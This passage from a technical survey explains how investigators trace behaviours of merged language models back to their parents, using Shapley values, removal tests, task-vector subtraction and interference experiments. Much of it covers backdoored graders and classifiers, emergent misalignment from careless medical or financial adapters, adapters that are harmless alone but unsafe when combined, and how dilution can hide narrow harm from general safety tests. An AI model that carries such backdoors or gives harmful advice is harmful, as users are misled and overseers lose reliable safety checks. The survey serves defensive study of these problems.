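| Code | 0 |
| Role-play | 0 |
| Medical and code | 30 |
| Medical and role-play | 30 |
| Code and role-play | 30 |
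| All three | 40 |

Removing any one parent from the full merge lowers the rate by 10 points, so all three score the same on the plain removal test. The Shapley values are 23.3 points for the medical parent and 8.3 each for the other two, which add up to 40. The interaction for a pair is now the average of its values with and without the third parent. It is +20 for code and role-play, because neither adds anything without the other, whether or not the medical parent is present. Together they add 30 points without the medical parent and 10 with it. The interaction is −10 for medical paired with either code or role-play, because the medical parent partly duplicates what the other two do together. The medical parent alone and the other two together can each produce the bad advice, so a developer who removed only the medical parent would still have a model that gives it 30 per cent of the time.

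All these values depend on how the investigator builds the smaller merges. In the example with the 0.6 threshold, fixed re-merges give an interaction of +1 and rescaled ones give −1 for the same two parents. The values also depend on the scale, since an interaction measured in percentages can disappear in log-odds. An average of no models does not exist, so an investigator using rescaled re-merges has to choose a value for the empty set. The base model is the natural choice.

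### The cost of testing every combination

Leave-one-out needs one new merge for each parent. Exact Shapley values need a score for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ parents, which is 8 subsets for three parents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. With three parents and rescaled re-merges of an average, the investigator already has the base, the parents and the full merge, so only the three pairs need to be built. Fixed re-merges also require each parent alone at its reduced coefficient, which brings the number of new models to six.

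Evaluating the merges usually takes longer than making them. In *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, Alipour and Amiri (2026) timed both for language models and found that an evaluation took about six minutes and a merge took negligible time. Five contributors required 32 evaluations, one for each subset of contributors, or 3.2 hours. Training a new model for each subset as well would have brought the total to 35.2 hours.

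With many parents, an investigator can sample subsets at random instead of testing all of them. Alipour and Amiri give a guarantee for this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sampling error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2m}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $m$ is the number of sampled differences for a parent and $R$ is the width of the range they can fall in. A parent can raise or lower a rate by up to 1, so $R$ is 2. Estimating its value to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence then takes 738 samples. With ten parents there are only 512 sets of others to test each parent against, so testing all of them is cheaper than relying on the guarantee. Smaller samples may do well enough in practice. In tests with nine contributors, the estimates improved steadily as the number of samples rose from 9 to 256.

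### Merging in place of retraining

Alipour and Amiri developed their method to price training data. A buyer wants to know how much each seller's dataset would add to a model trained on all of them, but can't retrain for every combination or look at the data before paying. Each seller therefore fine-tunes a copy of the same base model, and the buyer scores merges of those copies. The merges use task arithmetic with one coefficient $\alpha$ for all sellers, so if $\alpha$ also stays the same for every subset, leaving out a seller is a fixed re-merge.

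Their main theorem limits the gap between a seller's Shapley value from retraining, $\phi_i$, and the value from merging, $\hat\phi_i$:

$$|\phi_i - \hat\phi_i| \le \bigl[\,n(1+\alpha n) + (n-1)(1+\alpha(n-1))\,\bigr]\,L\,C, \qquad C = \binom{h+2}{2}H_{\max}G_{\max}$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, $h$ is the number of training steps, and $H_{\max}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the largest curvature and gradient. The proof starts from an earlier bound of $s(\alpha s+1)C$ on the distance between a merged model and a jointly trained one, for $s$ sellers. Multiplying this by $L$ bounds the difference in loss. Each term of the Shapley formula compares a model with at most $n$ sellers to one with at most $n-1$. Adding the bounds for those two sizes gives the expression in brackets.

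At a coefficient of 0.4, the bracket is 10.2 for three sellers and 75 for nine. Setting $\alpha$ to $1/n$ makes the bracket grow only in proportion to the number of sellers, but usually gives a worse merge. The theorem assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, that effects beyond the second order are negligible and that $L$ exists. Ordinary fine-tuning uses small batches, and nobody normally knows $L$, $H_{\max}$ or $G_{\max}$ for a language model. The bound explains why merging might approximate retraining, and why the approximation gets worse with more sellers or longer training, but an investigator can't use it to work out the size of the error in a given case.

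The experiments are better evidence. With nine text datasets and Flan-T5, a small Google model, the ranking from merging had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from retraining, where 1 means the same order. With Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, the correlations ranged from 0.87 to 1. The test with these larger models was easier, however, because the experimenters gave each seller a clearly different amount of relevant data, and one seller had none.

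Someone investigating a finished merge doesn't need this approximation, because they are studying the merge itself and $v(S)$ comes directly from it. The theorem becomes relevant if they ask about the medical dataset rather than the medical parent, for instance whether the same data would have made a jointly trained model reckless.

Alipour and Amiri also flipped a growing fraction of one seller's labels at random, and that seller's estimated value fell steadily until it became negative. This shows that the method can detect a harmful contributor when there is only one, which is the case leave-one-out also handles well.

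The method's privacy feature would make it less useful in an investigation. To stop the buyer from seeing any seller's model, the private version skips every comparison that starts with fewer than two sellers. With three parents, this leaves one comparison per parent, so the estimate is the leave-one-out value divided by three. An investigator could no longer use it to find that two parents are each enough to produce the behaviour, because that requires testing each one alone.

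### Shapley values for merged and generated text

Maiti and colleagues applied Shapley values directly to averaged language models. They took four models of about 7 billion parameters that solve school maths problems in several languages, averaged every subset and measured each average's accuracy. The four models scored between 35.5 and 50.9 per cent on their own, and an equal average of all four scored 47 per cent. The models their selection method had picked also had the highest Shapley values. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the selection method had used scores from the same benchmark.

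They also calculated values for pairs and triples of models, treating each group as a single player. A group's value includes what each model contributes separately, so it isn't a measure of interaction. Two strong models can form a strong pair without affecting each other.

Better evidence of interaction comes from their merge of three 70-billion-parameter models for calling functions. The merged model succeeded on 32 of the 380 tasks that all three parents failed. In one of these, the user wanted a sculpture exhibition "in the upcoming month". Each parent put "upcoming" in the month field, whereas the merged model correctly left it out. Testing the parents alone would not have predicted that success, and the same could be true of a fault. But the comparison did not include the base model, which may already have been able to do some of the 32 tasks before fine-tuning suppressed the ability.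 Others may be near-misses that a small change in the weights corrected.

An investigator who cares about one particular reply can measure the probability of that reply instead of a rate. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed this for paying the owners of training data. Their measure is the log-probability that a model trained on a given set of sources would generate the same content:

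$$v(S) = \log p_S(x \mid Q)$$

Here $x$ is the generated text or image and $Q$ is the prompt. For a merged model, $x$ could be the advice to put everything into options, and $p_S$ the probability of that advice under a merge of the parents in $S$. The measure changes smoothly even when the reply is too rare to appear in a few hundred samples. When training involves randomness, the method averages $v(S)$ over that randomness.

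Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on combinations of five text sources and calculated each source's Shapley value for a medical abstract. Medical abstracts had the highest value, full-length medical papers also scored high, and European Parliament proceedings had a negative value. Wang and colleagues warn that leave-one-out can miss interactions between sources, especially when sources duplicate one another. The two medical sources are a natural example, because either could partly make up for the loss of the other.

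The payment rule turns Shapley values into percentages, a step investigators should be careful about copying. For images unrelated to any of the owners' work, the rule gave all the owners nearly equal shares. That is harmless when dividing a small fee, but if a report assigned three parents a third of the blame each, readers couldn't tell whether all of them contributed or none did. Unscaled values show the difference. For a mathematical text, four of the five sources had very low or negative values, and only Wikipedia stood out.

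### Subtraction without the original parent

If a merge is a plain sum, subtracting a parent removes it exactly, but this requires the parent's weights. Without them, an investigator might train a stand-in for the unwanted behaviour and subtract that. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, shows that this can be unreliable.

The result depends heavily on how the stand-in was trained. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) fine-tuned copies of CLIP on the material to forget and subtracted the resulting task vectors. The accuracy that remained on that material varied by up to 15 percentage points with training settings such as the learning rate. The settings that removed the material best also did the most damage to everything else. They therefore train 10 to 30 stand-ins and subtract only the updates that have the same sign in all of them,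 which changes 5 to 10 per cent of the weights.

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) compares plain subtraction with a more selective method, mostly on image classifiers. Plain subtraction, used to make a model forget ten classes of dogs and cats, cut accuracy on those classes to 0.3 per cent. It also cut accuracy on test images of the other classes to 62.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for a model retrained without the dogs and cats. The selective method removed the ten classes just as thoroughly and scored 73.6 per cent on the others.

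The selective method calculates what to subtract for each layer. It takes the layer's whole task vector $\tau_m$ and looks for the part $\tau_F$ that minimises

$$\lVert(\tau_m - \tau_F)P_F\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\tau_F P_R\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert\tau_F\rVert^2$$

$P_F$ picks out the main directions that the layer's inputs take on the material to forget, and $P_R$ does the same for the material to keep. The first term removes the update's effect on the material to forget, the second protects the material to keep, and the third keeps the change small. To minimise the sum of these terms, the method subtracts a fraction $1/(1+\gamma+\lambda\sigma^2)$ of the update in each direction, where $\sigma$ is 0 for a direction that only the material to forget uses and 1 for a shared one. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, it removes all of the update in directions of the first kind and half of it in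 shared ones.

Despite its name, UNMERGE starts from a model trained on everything at once, not from a merge with a known parent to remove. Tang and colleagues state that such training is not additive, so the part they subtract is not something anyone trained separately. Removing the reckless advice from a merged model with this method would show that the advice depends on certain directions in the weights, but those directions could come from any parent. The method also needs the unwanted material to have something in common, and it did almost nothing when the images to remove were chosen at random. Most of the evidence comes from image models, although a first test on Llama-3.2-3B was promising.

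The same study shows why an investigator shouldn't judge removal by comparing weights. Two models retrained on the same data with different seeds differed by 72 to 73 per cent of the size of their weight changes. The original model, which had learned the unwanted classes, differed from a retrained one by 75 per cent. Almost all of that difference is due to the seed, so a model can behave like a clean copy even when its weights are very different.

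The same limits appear in work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate the behaviour by subtracting a clean model from a backdoored one trained for the same task:

$$b = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can train a model with a simple backdoor of their own, then subtract the weights of a clean model trained on the same task. Most of what the two models learned about the task cancels out, leaving a vector that mainly represents the backdoor. The defender then subtracts this vector from the merged model. Pawlak and colleagues tested this on CLIP image models, merging one backdoored model with nine clean ones. Depending on the stand-in backdoor, the attack's success rate fell from 84.0 per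 cent to 66.8 or 65.3 per cent on one dataset, and from 27.3 per cent to 20.7 or 16.6 per cent on another. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than half a percentage point. Subtraction had almost no effect on the strongest attack on the first dataset, which still succeeded more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

These reductions are partial, and the second is hard to interpret. The 27.3 per cent rate before any defence had a standard deviation of 12.1 points, larger than the reduction from either stand-in. The reductions also don't identify a source, because the defender subtracted a vector that had never been part of the merge.

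Some of the triggers also worked on the base model and on merges made only of clean parents, so removing the backdoored parent could weaken the behaviour they caused without ending it. An investigator would discover this only by testing the base model and a merge with no suspect parent.

The definition of a backdoor vector also suggests a very good replacement parent. Suppose the investigator can retrain the medical parent on the same data with the careless answers taken out. Under task arithmetic or averaging, subtracting the difference between the two versions, multiplied by the medical parent's coefficient $\alpha$, gives exactly the merge that the developer would have made with the clean version:

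$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \alpha(\theta_{\text{careless}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})$$

The clean version of the parent keeps the medical knowledge and probably has a task vector of similar size. If the reckless advice stops, the careless answers are a much more likely cause than medical training in general. But the random seed can account for most of the difference between two training runs, so the investigator should also retrain the parent on its original, careless data and check that the advice comes back.

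### What a positive or negative result proves

If removing the medical parent reduces the reckless advice, then that parent affected the behaviour in that merge, with those other parents, that operator and those coefficients. The drop doesn't prove that the parent learned the behaviour. In the table of eight merges, removing the code parent also lowers the rate, although that parent never gives reckless advice alone. Each parent therefore needs to be tested alone, at full strength and at its coefficient in the merge, because a behaviour can fade as a parent's share falls.

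A drop in reckless advice can also mean that removing the parent broke the model. A model that can no longer follow a question about a redundancy payment won't recommend options, so it will appear less reckless. A single benchmark can easily miss such damage. When Maiti and colleagues merged 8-billion-parameter models with TIES and DARE, the merges scored about 55 per cent on a test of truthfulness, slightly above their parents. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, they fell from about 34 per cent to around 8. A check on general ability should therefore include several kinds of task, and at least one should require sensible financial answers.

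A change in the rate after removing a parent could also be due to chance. With 200 independent replies per model, a fall from 40 to 30 per cent has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so it is only just distinguishable from noise. Interactions are harder to measure because they combine four rates, and if all four are near 30 per cent, the standard error is about 6.5 points. When the recipe includes DARE, the investigator should also rebuild the full merge with several seeds. If changing the seed moves the rate as much as removing the medical parent does, the removal result is not evidence against that parent.

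If the advice continues after the medical parent is removed, the test shows only that this merge can produce it without that parent. The medical parent may still be enough to cause the advice when the others are absent. A rescaled re-merge makes its contribution easier to miss because rescaling strengthens the remaining parents, so the investigator should repeat the test with a fixed re-merge or a harmless replacement. The investigator can also remove parents in pairs. If the advice continues after each single removal but stops when the medical and code parents are both removed, at least one of those two must be present. Merging each of them with only the role-play parent will then show whether either one is enough.

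## Interference experiments: which behaviours survive a merge

In interference experiments, researchers merge parents whose behaviour they already know and measure how much of each behaviour is left. A removal test works in the opposite direction, from a finished merge back to its parents. Interference results show what to expect of a suspected parent before anyone rebuilds a merge. For instance, they can help researchers judge whether one parent that gives careless medical advice and makes up a third of the merge could be enough to make a model recommend options to someone with a redundancy payment.

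### Adapters with known behaviours

Zhou and Rodolà ran the experiment closest to that question. They merged publicly released LoRA adapters, each with one behaviour that its developers trained into it and another that emerged as a side effect. In one group, the trained behaviour was giving bad medical or risky financial advice. The side effect was broad misalignment, meaning harmful answers to general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Adapters for both subjects exist for two chat models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

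The other group consisted of activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. They were trained to answer yes-or-no questions about that activity. As a side effect, they could also extract a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. These adapters ran on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT.

Most of the merges followed one formula:

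$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{adapter}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{adapter}}$ is the task vector of the adapter under study, $\Delta W_{\text{other}}$ is the task vector of its partner, and $\lambda$ is the partner's share. Before mixing, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner so that its change to each weight matrix was as large as the first adapter's. A share of 0.5 therefore mixes the two equally in size as well as in coefficient, unlike Choudhary and colleagues' merge of refusal and grading parents.

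The outcome measure is retention, a behaviour's rate in the merge as a percentage of its rate in the original adapter. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. The judge's agreement was 0.79 with a second model and 0.80 with a human annotator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the human rated only 62 answers.

### When both parents carry the behaviour

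When Zhou and Rodolà merged the bad-medical and risky-financial adapters, 83 to 96 per cent of the broad misalignment survived at every share they gave the partner, from 0.1 to 0.6. These percentages are relative to the average of the two parents' own misalignment rates, weighted by their shares in the merge. The equal mix kept 95 per cent on Qwen and 92 per cent on Llama.

In an equal mix, the medical adapter has a coefficient of 0.5. It has almost no effect at that strength when merged with a harmless adapter, but two misaligned adapters at half strength produce nearly the full behaviour. This is expected if both adapters push the model in the same direction and the behaviour increases steeply as the total push grows.

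In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared three published Qwen2.5-14B adapters, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The adapters shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index where 1 means an identical direction, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

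The result means that an investigator can't tell careless parents apart by asking general questions. In the merge of medical and financial adapters, broad misalignment comes from both parents, but bad medical advice comes only from the medical one. The investigator should therefore ask about each parent's own subject, such as drug doses for the medical parent and input checking for the code parent. The question about the redundancy payment falls outside every parent's subject, so the answer is weak evidence of where the recklessness came from.

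### When only one parent carries it

A harmless partner removes broad misalignment much faster than its share would suggest. These are the percentages that Zhou and Rodolà found remaining from the bad-medical adapter:

| Harmless partner's share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

If retention were proportional to the coefficient, the last column would show 50 per cent. The table also allows rough estimates for a merge of three parents of equal size and share. With one careless parent, the harmless share is two thirds, and practically no broad misalignment should survive. With two careless parents that push in the same direction, the harmless share is one third, and interpolating between the columns gives retention of about 28 per cent for Qwen and 14 per cent for Llama. These figures support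 looking for a second careless parent, or an unusually large task vector, when a merge is plainly reckless about money.

The narrow, trained behaviour survives merging better than the broad misalignment does. With the harmless partner at a share of 0.4, the Qwen merge kept 37 per cent of the bad answers to medical questions but only 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà made 28 such comparisons, across four adapters and seven shares. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of them and significantly worse in none. Two other harmless partners, a maths adapter and a retrieval adapter, gave the same pattern.

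A merged model can therefore look safer than it is. A developer who dilutes a suspect adapter and then asks only general questions may find nothing wrong, while the model still gives dangerous medical advice. The order in which behaviours disappear can also help an investigator trace their source. Suppose the medical parent alone gives reckless advice about both medicine and money, while the merged model gives reckless advice about money but sound advice about medicine. Dilution should have removed the reckless money advice first, so this pattern is evidence that the medical parent is not the only source.

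Most of this loss probably comes from dilution rather than interference. The same ordering appeared when Zhou and Rodolà mixed in random weights, and when they scaled the adapter down with no partner. But a partner can also actively suppress a behaviour. When they merged the retrieval adapter without rescaling it, a 10 per cent share removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment. A suspected parent's coefficient is a poor guide to its effect if another parent strongly counteracts it.

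Zhou and Rodolà deleted parts of a single adapter to find out why the trained behaviour is more robust than the broad misalignment. On Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of the adapter's weight changes preserved 74 per cent of the broad misalignment and 86 per cent of the trained behaviour, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Keeping a random 60 per cent preserved around 30 per cent of the trained behaviour on Qwen and 20 per cent on Llama, but at most about 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. The trained behaviour seems to be stored more redundantly, so it can still work when some of the weight changes are missing.

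TIES was among the operators that weakened both behaviours most, although it keeps the largest changes. With the harmless partner at only 0.1, TIES kept 48 per cent of the broad misalignment on Qwen, compared with 85 per cent for a plain weighted sum and 86 per cent for DARE. Trimming by size without the sign election kept 76 per cent, which suggests that the election causes most of the loss. At an equal mix, every operator reduced both behaviours to almost nothing.

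How long a parent is trained also affects which behaviours survive a merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, on seven tasks for up to 2,048 steps. Between step 256 and the end, the parents' average accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9 per cent, but the accuracy of their merges fell by at least 2.4 points under every merging method except plain averaging. In the late steps, the parents mostly memorised a few difficult examples, and merging lost most of those while keeping the easy ones. The effect was larger for LoRA adapters than for fully fine-tuned models. A habit that runs through a parent's whole training set is therefore more likely to survive a merge than an oddity memorised from a handful of examples.

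### Planted behaviours

Dilution is easiest to study with a deliberately planted behaviour, because its source is certain. Cong and colleagues' fingerprints faded sharply under task arithmetic as the fingerprinted parent's share of the merge fell. Research on defending merged models against backdoors finds similar fading in some settings and very little in others.

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that grade other models' answers. The researchers planted a backdoor in a grader based on Mistral-7B, so that it gave top marks to answers containing a hidden trigger. The trigger worked on 93.8 per cent of answers. After they averaged the grader's weights equally with those of another grader, the trigger worked on none, and the merged grader agreed with a clean reference model slightly more often than the backdoored one had. Because there were only 80 test prompts,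 the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent after merging.

Both graders had planted backdoors, which seems to contradict the finding that shared behaviours survive. The likely explanation is that the backdoors shared a trigger but not a response. One grader gave each answer a mark out of five, and the other picked the better of two answers, so the second had never learned to award an undeserved five. If that is right, a behaviour counts as shared only when both parents give the same response to the same kind of question, and superficially similar faults in two parents may not reinforce each other.

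The results for image models are less reassuring. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six classifiers built on CLIP, two of them with backdoors. With the most accurate merging method, the triggers still worked on over 70 per cent of images from the two backdoored parents' tasks. Pawlak and colleagues merged a backdoored parent with nine clean ones, and on one dataset the backdoor was similarly persistent. There is evidently no fixed share of a merge below which a parent's planted behaviour always disappears.

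Yang and colleagues also found that backdoors spread to other tasks in a merge. The parent trained on photographs of house numbers was clean, but the trigger worked more often on those photographs in the merged model than in that parent. They suggest that the backdoor sat in weights that all the tasks use. The task on which a fault appears is therefore weak evidence about which parent it came from.

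It would be convenient if an investigator could measure both parents and interpolate to predict the merge. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derive a limit on how wrong this can be for a model's internal features. When the second model has a share of $\alpha$, the features differ from a straight interpolation by at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2}$$

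where $\delta$ is the difference between the two models' weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ bounds the curvature between them, the same curvature that produces second-order cross terms. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.09 at a share of 0.1 and 0.25 at an equal mix, so interpolation has the most room to fail in the middle. The formula gives only an upper limit. Even if the features did interpolate perfectly, a behaviour that switches on steeply would not, as the table for the medical adapter shows.

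### Whether one unsafe parent spoils a merge

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) states this worry in its title, and later papers cite it for claims of different strength. Choudhary and colleagues take it to show that a misaligned model can compromise the safety of a merge. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) goes further, saying that a single misaligned parent can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour. The weaker claim is reasonable, since a merge in which a bad-medical adapter has a 90 per cent share keeps most of that adapter's misalignment. But most later experiments find that a misaligned parent's share matters a great deal, whereas it would hardly matter if one such parent generally dominated.

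| Study | Less safe parent | Its weight in the merge | Safety of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Rodolà | Adapter tuned on bad medical advice | Share of 0.5 | About 1 per cent of the broad misalignment left |
| Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* | Medical or financial model | Coefficient of 1, same as the safe parent | Equal to the safe parent |
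| *BYOL* (2026) | Model adapted to Chichewa or Māori | Share of 0.6 | Close to the safe parent on English tests |
| *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* | The pretrained base model | Varied from 0 to 1 | Toxicity rises gradually with the base's share |

These studies use "unsafe" in two senses. The adapters that Zhou and Rodolà merged had learned harmful behaviour. The domain models that Thakkar and colleagues used had learned medicine or finance without much safety training, so their task vectors may contain little that opposes a refusal. Adding one of these vectors to a safe chat model leaves its refusals largely intact. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) similarly found that when fine-tuning had made a model less safe, merging it with its earlier version restored much of the lost safety.

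Differences in merge coefficients explain a good part of the remaining disagreement. Thakkar and colleagues added the complete task vectors of the domain model and of the safe parent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The medical merge gave safe answers to 99.67 per cent of a set of harmful prompts. When they used SLERP on the full weights instead, safety was about 10 per cent lower. They suggest that interference between the parents caused the drop. A simpler explanation is that their SLERP merge lay about midway between the two models, which roughly halved the safe parent's contribution.

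Merge coefficients can mislead about each parent's influence when the task vectors differ in size. In the merge that Choudhary and colleagues studied, the parent trained to refuse harmful requests had the larger task vector, and its sign prevailed in 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts. If that parent had learned something harmful instead, the result would have looked like one bad parent spoiling the rest. When a bad parent seems to dominate a merge, the reason may often be only that its task vector is larger.

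The merge operator can change which parent's behaviour dominates. After Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal parent on less data, it refused 77 per cent of adversarial prompts on its own. Merging it with the grading parent by plain averaging gave a model with 58.8 per cent refusal and a grading accuracy of 10.5. With the same parents and coefficients, DARE followed by TIES gave 29.2 per cent refusal and a grading accuracy of 20. A report that attributes a behaviour to either parent, or rules a parent out, would therefore be incomplete without naming the operator.

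Whether a behaviour appears to survive a merge also depends on the measure. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, toxicity rose as more of the pretrained base went into the merge, but scores for hazardous knowledge stayed level, so only the toxicity test showed a loss of safety. *BYOL* tested its merges for bias and toxicity in English, which doesn't establish how they behave in the languages that the less safe parents had learned. A test for broad misalignment is perhaps the most likely to miss harm that remains, because broad misalignment fades before the narrow harm does.

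Thakkar and colleagues found an exception when they merged a Qwen2.5 maths model with its safe chat counterpart. The merged model was worse than its parents at both maths and safety, whereas a code model merged in the same way became safer and lost little performance. They think mathematical reasoning may be unusually sensitive to weight changes. The maths model's long additional training may also have given it a very large task vector, but this is a guess. Overall, the evidence favours a graded effect rather than a general rule that one bad parent determines the merged model's behaviour. An investigator should compare the sizes of the parents' task vectors before assuming that a careless medical parent had more influence than the other two.

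### Abilities that neither parent has

Zhou and Rodolà's third result concerns an ability that was strong only after joint training. The jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7 per cent of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5 per cent, so even the sum of their scores would be lower. Merges of the two single-task oracles, with several operators and many coefficients, scored only 6.2 to 12.6 per cent. The best merge kept 84 per cent of the joint oracle's trained skill but only 53 per cent of its ability to find the word.

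To see why, they measured how much of the joint oracle's task vector a weighted sum of the two parents' task vectors could reproduce. The best sum accounted for 37 per cent of its squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30 per cent on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Using separate coefficients for every weight matrix raised these figures to only 40 and 33 per cent. The missing part lay in directions in which neither parent's weights had moved. The parents' task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they were not cancelling each other out.

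Adding the missing part to the base model alone gave an accuracy of zero. Adding it in increasing amounts to the best weighted sum raised accuracy almost linearly, from 9.7 to 23.7 per cent. This test is more informative than the geometry, because training runs that differ only in random seed also end up far apart in weight space. Some of the 63 to 70 per cent that the parents did not reproduce may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

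If a model described as a simple merge has a strong ability that its listed parents almost lack, the description may be wrong. Someone may have trained the model further after merging, or left a parent off the list. Such an ability is only suggestive evidence, because results from one pair of oracles are not enough to show that merging never creates anything. Merges also sometimes make smaller gains over both parents, as the best oracle merge did by about three points.

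*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports clearer gains from merging an instruction-tuned model with its own pretrained base. On a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the best merges of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models scored over 4 points higher than their tuned parents. The base models did better than the tuned models on this test, but the merges still outscored them by at least 1.4 and 2.4 points respectively, a margin that can't be attributed to either parent alone.

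Merging can also make linguistic information easier to read from a model's internal states without improving its benchmark scores. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model with its maths and code relatives, using five merging operators. They then trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties, such as word form and sentence structure, from each model's last layer. For these two properties, many merges carried more readable information than either parent, most clearly in the maths merges. On ordinary benchmarks, the same merges mostly scored between their parents or below both.

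The internal scores were only weakly related to the behavioural scores. A classifier may detect information in the last layer that the model does not use. A clearer internal signal for "risky investment" in the merged model than in any parent would therefore not be enough to show that the merge had made the reckless advice more likely.

The same problem is more serious for safety testing. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters which are harmless alone can be unsafe when combined, so testing each parent separately does not show that the merge is safe.

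It is uncertain how far the three results from Zhou and Rodolà extend. They come from two families of adapters, and all the merges used LoRA, which leaves unchanged some parts of the network that full fine-tuning can change, such as the word embeddings and output layer. Choudhary and colleagues lost a trained grading skill in fully fine-tuned models, so trained behaviour is not always the last to disappear.

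### When the base model is the better answer

All the parents in a merge share a base model, and that base model is sometimes the best explanation of a behaviour. Nadaf's study makes the strongest case for this in emergent misalignment. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, on identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one careful. Because the words were the same, the difference in internal activity reflected only how the model represented the speaker. In each of four unrelated subjects, four directions out of 5,120 captured most of this difference. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

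Nadaf then tested whether these directions affect misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7 per cent of replies broadly misaligned. Blocking the directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of replies misaligned. The original model thus already contained a general representation of a reckless adviser, and careless training data of any kind seems to activate it.

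The careless parent, not the base model, still makes the difference between good and bad advice in a merge, since the base model alone gave no misaligned replies in 400 attempts. The base model does explain why a parent that learned only bad medical advice also gives bad financial advice. For an investigator deciding which training data to clean up, the place to look is therefore the parents' data.

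The mechanism is still uncertain. Nadaf tested one model, which was already instruction-tuned, so the directions may come from that stage rather than from pretraining. Blocking them also eliminated the bad medical advice that the adapter was supposed to learn, so the method may have removed the model's ability to play any bad adviser. Blocking them after fine-tuning removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so other mechanisms may also contribute.

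The same study includes a merge as a control. Nadaf trained one adapter on bad data from four subjects together, trained four more on one subject each, and merged those four by task arithmetic. The total amount of data was the same. The table shows how much each result raised the log-probability of prepared misaligned and aligned answers, compared with the original model:

| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Difference |
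|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four together | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 |
| Merge of four separate adapters | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |

Joint training has a larger effect than merging, by 12.6, on the measure in the first column, which Nadaf had chosen in advance as the main one, but merging has the larger effect, by 9.2, on the difference between the two kinds of answer. Whether training on the subjects together adds something that merging lacks therefore depends on the measure. The merge also increased misaligned answers less than three of its four parents did alone, so the parents' effects did not add up when they were merged.

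The first column is easy to misread. An adapter trained on harmless data from four subjects raised the figure for misaligned answers by 115.2, almost exactly as much as the merge of four harmful adapters did. Fine-tuning of any kind apparently makes both sorts of answer more probable. The harmful data did affect the model's actual replies, however. A judge model rated 26.9 per cent of replies as misaligned for the adapter trained on all four harmful subjects, compared with 1.0 per cent for the harmless adapter.

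The harmless adapter is a control that separates the base model's influence from that of the parents. In the redundancy payment example, an investigator could merge three harmless adapters on the same base, using the same operator and task vectors as large as those of the medical, code and role-play parents. If that merged model also recommends putting everything into options, the advice doesn't depend on anything careless in the parents' data, and the base model or the merging procedure is the more likely source.

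## Tracing one output back through the merged network

Removal tests and control merges measure how often a model misbehaves over many replies. Sometimes an investigator instead wants to know which parent's weights produced a single reply, such as the advice to borrow against the house and put everything into options. The methods that come closest to answering that question run the merged model on the prompt and use its internal activity as well as its weights.

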